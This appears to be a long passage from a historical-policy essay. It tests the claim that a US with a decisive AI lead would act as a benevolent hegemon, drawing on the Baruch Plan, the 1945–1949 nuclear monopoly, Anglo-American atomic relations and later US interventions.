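The Soviet position on controls softened a little. At the end of July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko still said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, though he agreed that the Security Council could impose sanctions. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. The following month Stalin approved a proposal from his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The historian David Holloway describes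 their cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote, but he still insisted on the veto over punishment.

Baruch then forced a decision, and on 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report based on his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In the *New York Herald Tribune*, Kihss (1946) called it a triumph for the Americans (*U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the Commission could only make recommendations, and its report went to the Security Council, where the Soviets could block it with the veto that was in dispute. According to OSTI, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviets made new proposals that June, and in the spring of 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the Commission reported an impasse. According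 to the IAEA, the agency that now inspects civilian nuclear plants, the Commission saw no useful purpose in further negotiation at its level.

### Did the United States mean it?

There is a case that the United States made its offer sincerely. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the people who designed the plan in the Acheson–Lilienthal report believed it could work. The report also openly told Americans that international control would probably hasten the end of their monopoly. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) gives a favourable account of Baruch's version too, in which the United States would guarantee the elimination of its entire stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb. In his reply to Baruch's resignation, Truman called the vote of ten to nothing a tribute to "the fairness of our proposal".

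The vote is weak evidence that the plan was fair. One of the ten votes was American, and Britain and Canada had helped to build the bomb. None of the other seven countries was a likely target. The Soviets expected the same kind of majority to run the new system, and Skobel'tsyn thought any controlling organisation would probably be American in reality.

A less flattering reading is that Washington shaped the offer so that the Soviets would refuse it, or so that the United States would keep its lead if they accepted. The historian Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, describes one version in which Baruch designed an "obvious propaganda ploy". The document that best supports this reading is the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946), a secret record of a discussion with military officers on 22 August. Admiral Turner pointed out that the United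 States had made "no definite commitment to destroy" its bombs, and thought it might be dangerous that the public believed otherwise. Hancock admitted that the delegation had not decided whether any bombs should remain in the world, and General Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for the Security Council. Groves stressed that the world must see Russia given every chance to accept, so that if it refused, Washington could count on support for whatever it then found necessary.

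The minutes do not prove bad faith. Nobody at the meeting said he wanted the talks to fail. Ferdinand Eberstadt, one of Baruch's advisers, opposed even considering an alternative plan, because people might then suspect the Americans of having made an unacceptable offer on purpose. He suggested that the bombs might pass from American trusteeship to a UN force before being destroyed. General Cabell raised the idea of distributing bomb components among several powers so that no country could use the bombs alone, much as Forethought's draft treaty for AI would divide the key to a model's weights. Others objected that this would make the bombs too slow to use. If the participants had only been pretending to negotiate, they would have had little reason to work through such details in secret.

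The minutes show how little the delegation would concede. Hancock said that it had no intention of compromising on basic principles, because its plan was already the minimum for effective control. Baruch was interested in another plan only if it was stronger. That position is defensible on the question of inspections, but harder to defend on the order of the stages. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had treated that order as negotiable and said it would not affect whether the finished system worked.

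Zaidi and Dafoe describe many of the plan's most powerful supporters as "cautious or cynical" cooperators. These were realists who cared mainly about American power. They were a minority among the elites who favoured international control, but they held high office. Some hoped to please a frightened public and to blame the Soviets if the talks failed. Byrnes wanted to keep atomic policy in his own department and away from Congress. Others thought Baruch had offered as much as the country safely could. They preferred no agreement to a larger concession because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. Groves signed the letter recommending the Acheson–Lilienthal report two months after telling Congress that without an enforceable world agreement, America and its dependable allies must have "exclusive supremacy".

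Truman is hard to classify. He was attracted to international control early in 1946 but had lost interest by the middle of the year, when he became convinced that concessions would not moderate Soviet foreign policy. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that from about then his administration negotiated only for propaganda. If they are right, Truman was already losing faith in the offer when the United States formally made it on 14 June.

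Many historians doubt that American sincerity mattered, because they think Stalin would have refused any offer. He wanted his own bomb and would not tolerate foreign inspectors. Holloway warns against reading the Soviet concessions of late 1946 as a sign that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. The concessions also served to deny the Americans any political gain from their atomic monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. But Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either, so this recollection leaves open how Stalin would have responded to an offer he believed was sincere.

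These readings are compatible. Oppenheimer could have meant what he wrote even if Baruch held out for terms that required little of the United States and Stalin was determined to refuse both men's proposals. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. They think very different circumstances might have, such as equality between the two powers in both nuclear and conventional arms, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. On that view, the American monopoly made it harder to negotiate an end to that monopoly.

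### The offer as evidence for the premise

The plan is some evidence for the benevolent-hegemon premise. No other country could have forced the United States to offer it, and most of the people who wrote it could have recommended keeping the bomb. The terms also respected other societies more than Stimson's first idea did. Baruch did not ask the Soviet Union to change its form of government, and he wanted to interfere as little as possible with each country's economic arrangements, although a survey of Soviet mines by foreigners would still have been intrusive.

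But a decisive AI advantage would remove most of the reasons for the offer. The joint declaration assumed that the atomic monopoly could not last, and the Acheson–Lilienthal report estimated that it would end within five to twenty years. The report also argued that a democracy reluctant to start wars would be at a disadvantage in a world where many countries could launch a surprise atomic attack. The United States therefore had a selfish interest in international control. A state that could keep every rival from building superintelligence would face no similar danger if it kept its lead.

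American officials disagreed about how long the monopoly would last, and those who expected it to end sooner were more willing to share, as Ikenberry's theory of strategic restraint would predict. Bush and James Conant thought in 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years, and they favoured sharing scientific information and setting up international inspection. Groves usually said twenty years and preferred supremacy. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, and the men differed in many other ways, but the episode gives no support to the hope that a government confident of a permanent lead would make a similar offer. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. A country could therefore lose more by giving up a lead in AI than by giving up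 one in nuclear weapons.

The plan's history is also discouraging about how long support for international control can last. Stimson made his case for it in September 1945, just before he retired, when it could do him little political harm. Truman, who was president throughout, lost interest within months, before the Republicans won control of Congress in November 1946. By the middle of 1947, even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegation to withdraw from the talks because he had decided that nobody could negotiate with the Soviets.

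Because the Soviets refused the plan, nobody knows whether the United States would have given up its last bomb. Under the December 1946 report, the Commission would have supervised the transition and decided when each stage was complete, and Hancock had told the generals in August that the decision could not be America's alone. In practice, however, the United States would have held its bombs until the final stage, with a friendly majority on the Commission and no date by which it had to stop making more. A government with a decisive lead in AI could likewise offer to share control once adequate safeguards were in effective operation, then keep judging the safeguards inadequate indefinitely.

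## How the United States used its nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

On 27 October 1945, President Truman told a Navy Day crowd in New York's Central Park that America's possession of the atomic bomb threatened no nation. He said Americans regarded it as a "sacred trust", and that because they loved peace, the world could be sure they would not violate it. According to Time's *The Presidency*, he also said the United States wanted no territory except bases, would use its forces to keep the peace and defend itself, and would recognise no government that a foreign power had imposed by force. These claims make up most of the benevolent-hegemon premise. The United States had nearly four years to live up to them before the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949.

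The victors of the First World War had used Truman's phrase "sacred trust" in the Covenant of the League of Nations to describe their duty towards former German and Ottoman possessions, whose peoples they thought could not yet govern themselves. A trustee is supposed to act for someone else's benefit. But other countries had not appointed the United States as their trustee and could not dismiss it, so in Pettit's terms it would be their master even if it treated them kindly.

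### Proposals for preventive war

The best evidence of American restraint is that the United States never attacked the Soviet Union. Several prominent people thought it should at least threaten to. General Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would let only firm allies make atomic weapons and would destroy the plants of any other country that tried. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued more than once between 1945 and 1948 for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of the bomb. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the West should order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany and raze their cities if they refused.

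The American writer James Burnham came closest to today's argument for a decisive US advantage in AI. In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), he claimed that the world would be safe only if a single power controlled atomic weapons, and that the only alternative to a communist world empire was an American one.

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that some of the armed forces' own advisers held similar views. In December 1947 the board that had evaluated the Bikini tests reported that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense" against atomic attack. It wanted the country to redefine aggression so that the armed forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to the White House with these paragraphs bracketed for the president's attention, and noted that such a change was a political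 decision for him. In his covering letter, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal described the proposal as a law that would oblige the president to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Truman did not adopt it. In April 1948 Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had served with the board, argued in a classified memorandum for a preventive atomic war.

These officers blurred the difference between preventive war and striking an enemy who is about to attack. General Orvil Anderson, main author of an official report on the bombing of Japan, argued that an enemy commits an act of war as soon as it builds a force intended to destroy America. A hegemon that accepted his definition could justify bombing a rival's data centres as self-defence.

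Historians disagree about how much support preventive war had. The strategist Bernard Brodie remembered its advocates as "a very small but earnest minority". Marc Trachtenberg thinks the impulse was much stronger than many scholars believe, according to H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians of international relations. The two views may conflict less than they seem to, because Trachtenberg's best-known article on the subject, "A Wasting Asset", covers 1949 to 1954, when the American advantage was shrinking.

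The most notorious public statements also came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said the United States should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. Anderson, by then head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterwards and lost his post. This timing fits Fearon's account of shifting power, in which a state has most reason to fight when it sees its advantage disappearing. Before August 1949 most American officials expected the monopoly to last for years.

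Truman opposed preventive war. He said in a radio address in September 1950 that it was a weapon of dictators, not of free countries, and he wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile thinks preventive war never became policy partly because Americans disliked the idea of attacking first, and partly because nobody could say what would justify it, for example whether a Soviet threat to defeat capitalism or a Soviet bomb would be enough.

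NSC 68, a review of American strategy written for Truman in April 1950, rejected preventive war. It predicted that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. A decisive advantage would remove the military obstacles, leaving only this moral objection.

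### London, Iran and Berlin

Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with when the wartime allies' foreign ministers met in London in September 1945. Molotov teased him by asking whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes replied that southerners carried their artillery in the hip pocket, and that if Molotov did not stop stalling he would pull out an atomic bomb and let him have it. The joke did not help, and the conference broke up without agreement.

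Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* explains that the Soviets became more stubborn because Stalin feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. Stalin therefore adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness". Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980), a history of American atomic policy in these years, also describes the monopoly as a diplomatic disappointment.

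The evidence for an atomic threat over Iran is weak. A wartime treaty required Soviet troops to leave northern Iran by 2 March 1946, but they stayed until May. Truman said in 1952 that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, and Senator Henry Jackson later recalled Truman saying he had threatened to use the bomb. The White House corrected the 1952 claim within hours, and State Department historians have found no ultimatum in the files. The United States did protest, and it supported Iran at the United Nations. Iran's prime minister also promised Moscow an oil concession, which the Iranian parliament rejected in 1947, after the troops had left. Stalin therefore had other reasons to withdraw, and the case is not evidence that atomic coercion worked or even that anyone attempted it.

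Truman came closer to a threat in July 1948, after the Soviets had cut the roads and railways to the western sectors of Berlin. He sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain, the type that had destroyed Hiroshima. Holloway calls the wider deployment to Europe the most overt use of the bomb in support of foreign policy in this period, although these aircraft lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs. Stalin may have known the deployment was a bluff, because his agent Donald Maclean worked on atomic matters at the British embassy in Washington. Soviet forces harassed the Western airlift but did not shoot down its planes, and Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949. The bombers may have discouraged him from escalating, but the success of the airlift and a Western embargo on eastern Germany would explain why he gave up.

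According to Holloway, Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union. The bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but less willing to compromise. It also made Americans more willing to promise to defend other countries, above all through the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. Western European governments wanted this promise, and most West Berliners wanted the airlift. Americans therefore used the bomb's influence mostly to protect people who asked for protection, which is evidence for the premise.

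The London conference is less reassuring. Byrnes did try to use the monopoly to win concessions, and he turned to negotiation after that failed. If his hints had produced immediate concessions, he would have learned that threats work. Threats backed by a decisive advantage in AI would work, if that advantage is what advocates say it is.

### The broken partnership with Britain and Canada

Truman promised less about sharing nuclear knowledge than about peace. He said on Navy Day that he would soon discuss atomic energy with Britain and Canada, but not how to make a bomb. Press Association's *U.S. Foreign Policy*, a dispatch from London, reported that the British newspapers paid most attention to his remarks about the bomb. Their interest was understandable, because British research in 1940 and 1941 had helped persuade Americans that a bomb was possible, and in 1943 Britain had put aside its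 own project to become junior partner in the American one. Canada had supplied uranium and housed a joint reactor laboratory in Montreal.

The United States had also made promises to the two allies. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, it needed Britain's consent to use the bomb, and Britain formally consented to the attacks on Japan in July 1945. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a note committing their governments to continue full collaboration after the war until both agreed to end it. After Roosevelt's death, American officials could not find their copy, because someone had filed it among naval papers. In November 1945, Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". When Attlee asked the following spring for help in designing atomic plants, Truman answered that the statement did not oblige him to give it.

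The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, then banned exchanges of information with other countries on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. It also created a legal category of secret atomic information, called restricted data, with penalties that included death for anyone who passed it on in order to injure the United States. The act made no exception for the countries that had helped produce the information. Few members of Congress knew about the Quebec Agreement, and Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the act, later said that he would have written it differently if he had known.

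Congress had a respectable reason for secrecy. In early 1946 the public learned that a Soviet spy ring had operated in Canada and that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the joint project, had passed secrets to it. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the allies no way to meet American concerns and resume the partnership. In January 1947, five months after the act shut Britain and Canada out of the American programme, Truman said that the United States sought no monopoly in atomic energy and asked only for sufficient safeguards against its military use, according to *Collective Security*, a newspaper report of his annual message.

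The British veto lasted a little longer. Leading senators learned of it in 1947 and were appalled that a foreign government had a say in American use of the bomb. One of them, Bourke Hickenlooper, told the State Department that he would oppose further economic aid to Britain unless it gave up the veto and much of its uranium. Britain, which was nearly bankrupt, gave up the veto in January 1948 and let the United States have all the uranium mined in the Belgian Congo for the next two years. In return it received information in nine areas, none of which concerned making weapons.

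This episode is serious evidence against the premise because it involved the closest of allies. The United States made a promise while it needed British scientists and abandoned it when it no longer did. It coerced Britain only mildly, but it used Britain's dependence on American money to remove the only check a foreign government had on its use of the bomb. Britain got a little information in return for giving up its veto because it still had uranium to trade, whereas a self-sufficient United States would need nothing from its allies.

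Nobody planned the whole sequence, and many of those involved acted in good faith. Roosevelt had made his promises in secret, Truman inherited them, and Congress passed the law without knowing about them. That does little to reassure a foreign government wondering whether an American promise will last. Britain responded by deciding in January 1947 to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. Congress relaxed the ban enough to restore a close partnership in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb and again had something to contribute.

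### The Marshall Plan and its conditions

American economic policy was far more generous. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, most of it in grants. That was nearly 5 per cent of a year's American output at the time. The recipients included two recent enemies, Italy and western Germany, and European governments did much of the work of dividing the money. In a June 1948 speech, Truman claimed similar generosity in the peace settlement, saying that the United States had sought no territory, asked for only token reparations and quickly dismantled the greatest military machine ever built (Truman Library, 1948).

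Postwar American aid is probably the best example of a dominant democracy sharing its wealth. It is also close to what advocates of a decisive AI lead propose, because the United States gave away money, food and machinery but kept its most powerful technology to itself. It did share some benefits of that technology. From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission shipped radioactive isotopes to foreign hospitals and laboratories, over the objections of one commissioner, Lewis Strauss, who feared that they might have military uses. A hegemon could similarly share AI-designed medicines while keeping the models that designed them.

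The United States was competing with the Soviet Union when it offered Marshall Plan aid. American officials feared that poverty would bring communists to power in France and Italy, and American exporters needed customers who could pay. The United States formally invited the Soviet Union to take part but expected it to refuse, and Molotov walked out of the talks in July 1947. Kindleberger's theory explains the generosity well enough, but neither the Marshall Plan nor the isotope shipments can show whether Americans would have paid as much to help countries whose loyalty and trade did not matter to them.

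American aid also gave Washington influence over other countries' politics. Before Italy's election in April 1948, Secretary of State George Marshall warned that a communist victory would end American aid to the country, and the CIA secretly financed the communists' opponents. Italians still had a real choice, and most of the alternatives were more democratic than Stalin's, but the CIA was covertly interfering in a free election. The United States put the same kind of pressure to better use in Indonesia. It suspended aid to the Dutch administration there in December 1948 and hinted that it might cut off the Netherlands too, which helped persuade the Dutch to accept Indonesian independence the following year. The record from this period therefore supports the premise's claim about self-government only in part.

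### Nine bombs and a Red Army

The United States may have refrained from attacking the Soviet Union by choice or because it could not have won. The declassified stockpile figures make the second explanation more plausible than the word "monopoly" suggests. The first column below gives the official totals from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, which the Pentagon's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010) still cites for the years before 1962. The second column gives the figures from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, which are higher throughout.

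| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

David Rosenberg, a historian of early American nuclear planning, gives the totals of 9, 13 and 50 as mid-year counts, so part of the gap between the two series may come from counting at different times. In both series the arsenal was tiny until 1948, when tests of better designs allowed the country to make more bombs from the same material. Military planners thought they needed about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Someone present when Truman learned the true size of the stockpile in 1947 recalled that he "looked grim and gray".

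The United States could have done even less at short notice than these totals suggest. The early bombs had to be assembled before use, and Rosenberg found that assembling one took 39 men more than two days. Each bomb weighed about five tons, and to load it the crew had to lower it into a pit, roll the bomber over it and hoist it aboard. Through 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry one, all from a single group in New Mexico. In January 1949 Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered his crews to make a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, at night and from high altitude. By his account, no aircraft completed the mission as planned.

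The Soviet army was the other obstacle. American forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and Gentile reports that planners expected the Soviets to overrun much of western Europe easily. The usual Western estimate was 175 Soviet divisions. Matthew Evangelista argued in 1982 that this was badly misleading, since only about a third of the divisions were at full strength. But American leaders acted on that estimate, and as long as they believed it, the Soviet threat to western Europe in effect deterred the United States.

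In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon told the Joint Chiefs that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would not break the people's will and might even unite them. In the war plan that followed, as Holloway describes it, the Western allies would lose the European mainland, hold Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back as they had in 1942–45. People planning such a war could not have thought the bomb gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

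Most officials also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. American experts had expected the first Soviet bomb no earlier than 1952, and probably later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. When air samples showed that the Soviets had already tested one, Louis Johnson, who had succeeded Forrestal as secretary of defense, at first preferred to believe there had been a laboratory accident. Herken attributes part of this confidence to Groves, who had tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium in partnership with Britain and believed he had nearly succeeded. The Soviets used poorer ore from Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. The mistake may have helped to keep the peace, since a government that knew it had only months left would have had a stronger reason to use the monopoly while it lasted.

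### Truman's horror of the bomb

Obstacles were only part of the explanation. The historian Wellerstein (2025) argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman's own feelings also played a large part. According to Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein argues that Truman thought Hiroshima was mainly a military target and did not expect the attack on Nagasaki. The day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission, citing the horror of killing so many people. From then on he kept the bomb under his own authority because, in Wellerstein's words, "he wanted the power to make sure they were not used again" (quoted in Lauder, *The Burden of the Bomb*).

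In July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, David Lilienthal wrote in his journal that Truman had refused to treat the bomb as a military weapon because it was "used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". Rosenberg found that two months earlier Truman had responded to a war plan built around atomic bombing by ordering an alternative without it, partly because he doubted that the American public would let him use the bomb for aggression. Forrestal soon stopped work on the alternative.

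Truman's horror did not stop him from preparing to use atomic weapons again. Forrestal recorded in September 1948 that the president prayed he would never have to order another atomic attack but would do so if necessary. That month Truman endorsed a policy requiring the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons promptly. He also presided over the growth of the arsenal and later authorised the hydrogen bomb, in Ross's account under heavy anti-communist pressure at home.

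The two explanations are hard to separate, because a reluctant president and a weak arsenal would both lead the United States not to attack. The growth of the stockpile helps a little, since it increased thirteenfold between 1947 and 1949 while Truman remained opposed to preventive war. But his planners still thought they could not win quickly. I would read such a record cautiously for any government. Either reason alone was probably enough to prevent an attack, and no one can say how Truman would have behaved with 5,000 bombs and no Red Army in Germany.

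If Wellerstein is right about Truman, the case supports the premise that the United States would show restraint, but weakens the claim that its restraint would last. The restraint would have come from one president's reaction to Nagasaki rather than from an institution, and his successor, Eisenhower, did not share that reaction. Holloway quotes Eisenhower telling his advisers in March 1953 that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed.

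The United States treated the people of Bikini Atoll, who had no army or powerful ally, worse than it treated the Soviet Union. In early 1946 an American officer asked the 167 islanders to leave their homes so that the navy could test atomic bombs there, which he said was for the good of mankind. They agreed, though it is hard to see how they could have refused. The navy moved them to an atoll without enough food, and by early 1948 they were close to starving. In 1947 the United States became trustee of these islands under the United Nations, whose Charter describes governments' duty to peoples who do not yet govern themselves as a "sacred trust". This case does not outweigh the Marshall Plan, but it is one of the few from these years in which nothing outside the United States limited its actions.

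### The limits of the nuclear analogy

A decisive lead in AI is supposed to remove the external limits that the United States faced after 1945. A few troubled reactors produced plutonium for bombs slowly, but a government with enough computers can copy an AI system as often as it likes. In 1948 a bomber had to find its way across thousands of miles of defended territory. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness describes a possible future in which swarms of mouse-sized drones slip past an enemy's defences and sabotage its nuclear forces before it can use them. The Soviet Union could credibly respond to an atomic attack by invading western Europe, but Aschenbrenner expects a rival of the AI leader to have no comparable response.

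A decisive AI advantage might also remove the reason Truman was reluctant to use the bomb. He hated it because it killed women and children by the tens of thousands. An AI system that disabled a country's weapons, communications and leadership with few deaths would be more humane than an atomic attack, so a president could use it with an easier conscience. Horror at mass killing would therefore do less to protect other countries from coercion.

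The four years in which the United States had a nuclear monopoly and did not attack the Soviet Union are only weak evidence that American character prevents such attacks, because the obstacles to attacking were so large. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that character restrains the United States and that only obstacles do. The chance of four years without an attack was perhaps 95 per cent if character restrains it and 80 per cent if only obstacles do, so those years should raise confidence in the character explanation from 50 per cent to 54 per cent. Without the obstacles, the 80 per cent figure might have been only 30 per cent, and confidence would have risen to 76 per cent. These percentages are guesses, but any set that assumes large obstacles gives a similar result.

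Part of American restraint in 1945–1949 was letting the nuclear monopoly end. The United States did not bomb Soviet reactors or threaten war to stop their construction, as Groves and Russell would have had it do. An American government that wanted to keep a decisive advantage in AI could not be so passive. This further difference counts against citing Truman's restraint in support of a permanent lead.

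### The nuclear order that came later

Aschenbrenner calls the exchange of peaceful technology for nonproliferation, backed by American power, "the only path that's been shown to work". But the dates do not fit a model in which one country has already won. Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace in December 1953, when the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for four years and Britain for one. The Soviets had also tested their first thermonuclear device by then, which spurred the programme, according to *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace* (Sokolski, 2024).

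The International Atomic Energy Agency was established in 1957, with the Soviet Union as a founding member. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, after France and China had also built bombs. The United States made the Soviets one comparable offer while it still had its monopoly, the Baruch Plan, and they turned it down. That offer is a closer precedent than the agency or the treaty for Aschenbrenner's plan, in which Washington approaches China when the United States is about to win the AI race.

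American motives were mixed even in 1953. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower's proposal was meant to share civilian technology and prevent the spread of weapons. In her account, it was also meant to make nuclear development respectable despite its risks, draw public attention away from its military side and shape the emerging world order.

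Aschenbrenner could reply that superiority mattered more than monopoly. The United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons in 1953, by the Energy Department's count, and the Soviet Union had far fewer. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build nuclear weapons, and American pressure helped stop weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. This is a good argument that a leading state can help run a nonproliferation system. But the Soviet Union helped write the Non-Proliferation Treaty and discouraged its own allies from building bombs, and the Quincy Institute argues that nonproliferation has a better chance when the great powers work together. The record therefore supports cooperation between rivals at least as well as it supports one state's supremacy.

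The system has only partly worked. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. But India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. A superintelligence programme built from shared AI could be harder to detect than a reactor and much more dangerous.

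In the treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain also promised to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but the countries without bombs could not enforce this promise. By 2009 the American stockpile had fallen 84 per cent from its 1967 peak, to 5,113 warheads, according to the Pentagon's 2010 figures. Many of those reductions accompanied the easing of the Cold War and agreements with Moscow, which had its own arsenal to bargain with.

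## The American record as leading power after 1949

The nuclear monopoly is a single case, and the obstacles to attacking the Soviet Union make it hard to interpret. The United States has remained the most powerful country in the world since the monopoly ended in 1949, and it had no equal after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. In those decades it used force, overthrew governments or helped other countries hundreds of times, and scholars have counted many of these cases.

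### The hegemony that Kristol and Kagan wanted

Kristol and Kagan (1996) put forward an earlier form of the benevolent-hegemon premise in *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy*, which urged the United States to pursue "benevolent global hegemony" and keep it as far into the future as possible. They wrote that in the previous six months the US Navy had helped deter China from attacking Taiwan, 20,000 American troops had gone to the former Yugoslavia to enforce a peace agreement, and Washington had prevented a military coup in Paraguay. They argued that most major powers welcomed this role and that America's allies feared its withdrawal more than its dominance.

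Kagan and Kristol wanted to add $60 billion to $80 billion a year to a defence budget of about $260 billion, so that countries such as China and Iran would see that competing with the United States was futile. Advocates of a decisive AI lead hope for much the same effect. In a later restatement, *The Present Danger*, published in The National Interest, Kagan and Kristol gave the comparative version of the premise, warning that China and Russia would shape the international system quite differently if American influence declined.

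Kristol and Kagan believed that America's moral goals and its interests were "almost always in harmony", so they had little to say about what should happen when the two conflicted. Their idea of benevolent hegemony included policies that would eventually change the regimes in Iran, Cuba and China. In January 1998 both men signed a public letter urging President Clinton to remove Saddam Hussein from power in Iraq, which the United States did five years later.

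### Uses of force

The fullest count of American military action comes from the Military Intervention Project at Tufts University. In *Introducing the Military Intervention Project*, Kushi and Toft (2022) report almost 400 interventions between 1776 and 2019, half of them since 1950 and more than a quarter since the end of the Cold War. These shares imply about 2.4 interventions a year from 1950 to 1990 and 3.4 a year afterwards. In *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025) find a significant increase after 1990, using statistical models that allow for earlier interventions and other likely causes. They caution that the increase is in American intervention and not necessarily in conflict worldwide.

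The kind of intervention changed too. According to Responsible Statecraft's *post-9/11 era one of the most militarily aggressive in US history* (2022), the project's data show that the United States was about as hostile as its rivals until the end of the Cold War, then escalated while they de-escalated. In recent years it has made few threats or shows of force and has instead used force directly, 30 times by the project's count. One would expect this pattern from Jervis's account of unchecked power.

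The totals depend heavily on how an intervention is defined. Kushi and Toft include threats, displays of force and confirmed covert operations, and count each as one intervention, the same as the invasion of Iraq. An earlier version of their dataset, described in the Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Intervention Project*, had more than 500 cases. A much narrower count, limited to deployments of at least 500 soldiers, finds 53 by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia combined between 1946 and 2000. The rise after the Cold War appears in both versions of the Tufts data and is more trustworthy than either total.

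Monteiro counted years at war, using a standard list of wars between states. Great powers spent on average 18 per cent of their years at war between 1816 and 1945, and 16 per cent during the Cold War. The United States, as the only great power left, was at war for 59 per cent of the years from 1990 to 2011. The earlier averages include many great powers that were at peace while others fought, so it is fairer to compare the United States with its own earlier record. On the figures he cites, it was at war in about 15 per cent of the years before 1990.

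That is still a large increase, but 11 of the 13 war years after 1990 come from Afghanistan, where the United States went to war after al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people on American soil. In a review of the article, Wohlforth (2012) called Monteiro's measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". Monteiro also counts wars begun, a measure less sensitive to one long war. He finds four involving the United States in those 22 years, compared with three involving either superpower in the 44 years before.

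### Coups, elections and imposed governments

Counts of open force miss most US attempts to replace foreign governments. O'Rourke (2018), in *Covert Regime Change*, searched American archives and found 64 covert attempts and six overt ones during the Cold War. Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021), discussing the book, report that 39 per cent of the covert attempts replaced the targeted leader. The United States was most likely to succeed against weak democratic allies. Targeted countries were more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing in the following years, especially if the attempt failed.

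O'Rourke argues that American leaders acted for security, not out of greed or ideology. If she is right, a country without rivals might have less reason to overthrow other governments. Grauer objects that by realist logic a new leader in the same country faces the same pressures, so replacing leaders should seldom make anyone safer. He also finds it odd that a rational government kept doing something that usually failed. Rovner suggests this may be because leaders take more risks when they can deny responsibility. Secrecy also protects them from the domestic criticism that the premise relies on.

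Levin (2016), *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers*, counted 117 interventions between 1946 and 2000, affecting about one in nine competitive national elections. The United States was responsible for 81 and the Soviet Union or Russia for 36. To be counted, an intervention had to be deliberate, favour one side and carry a significant cost, so mere praise for a candidate was excluded. Almost two thirds of the interventions were secret. In the Philippines in 1953, the methods included drugging a candidate before a press conference. On average, an intervention raised the favoured side's vote share by about three percentage points. A swing of that size from winner to loser would have changed the outcome of half of the American presidential elections held since 1960.

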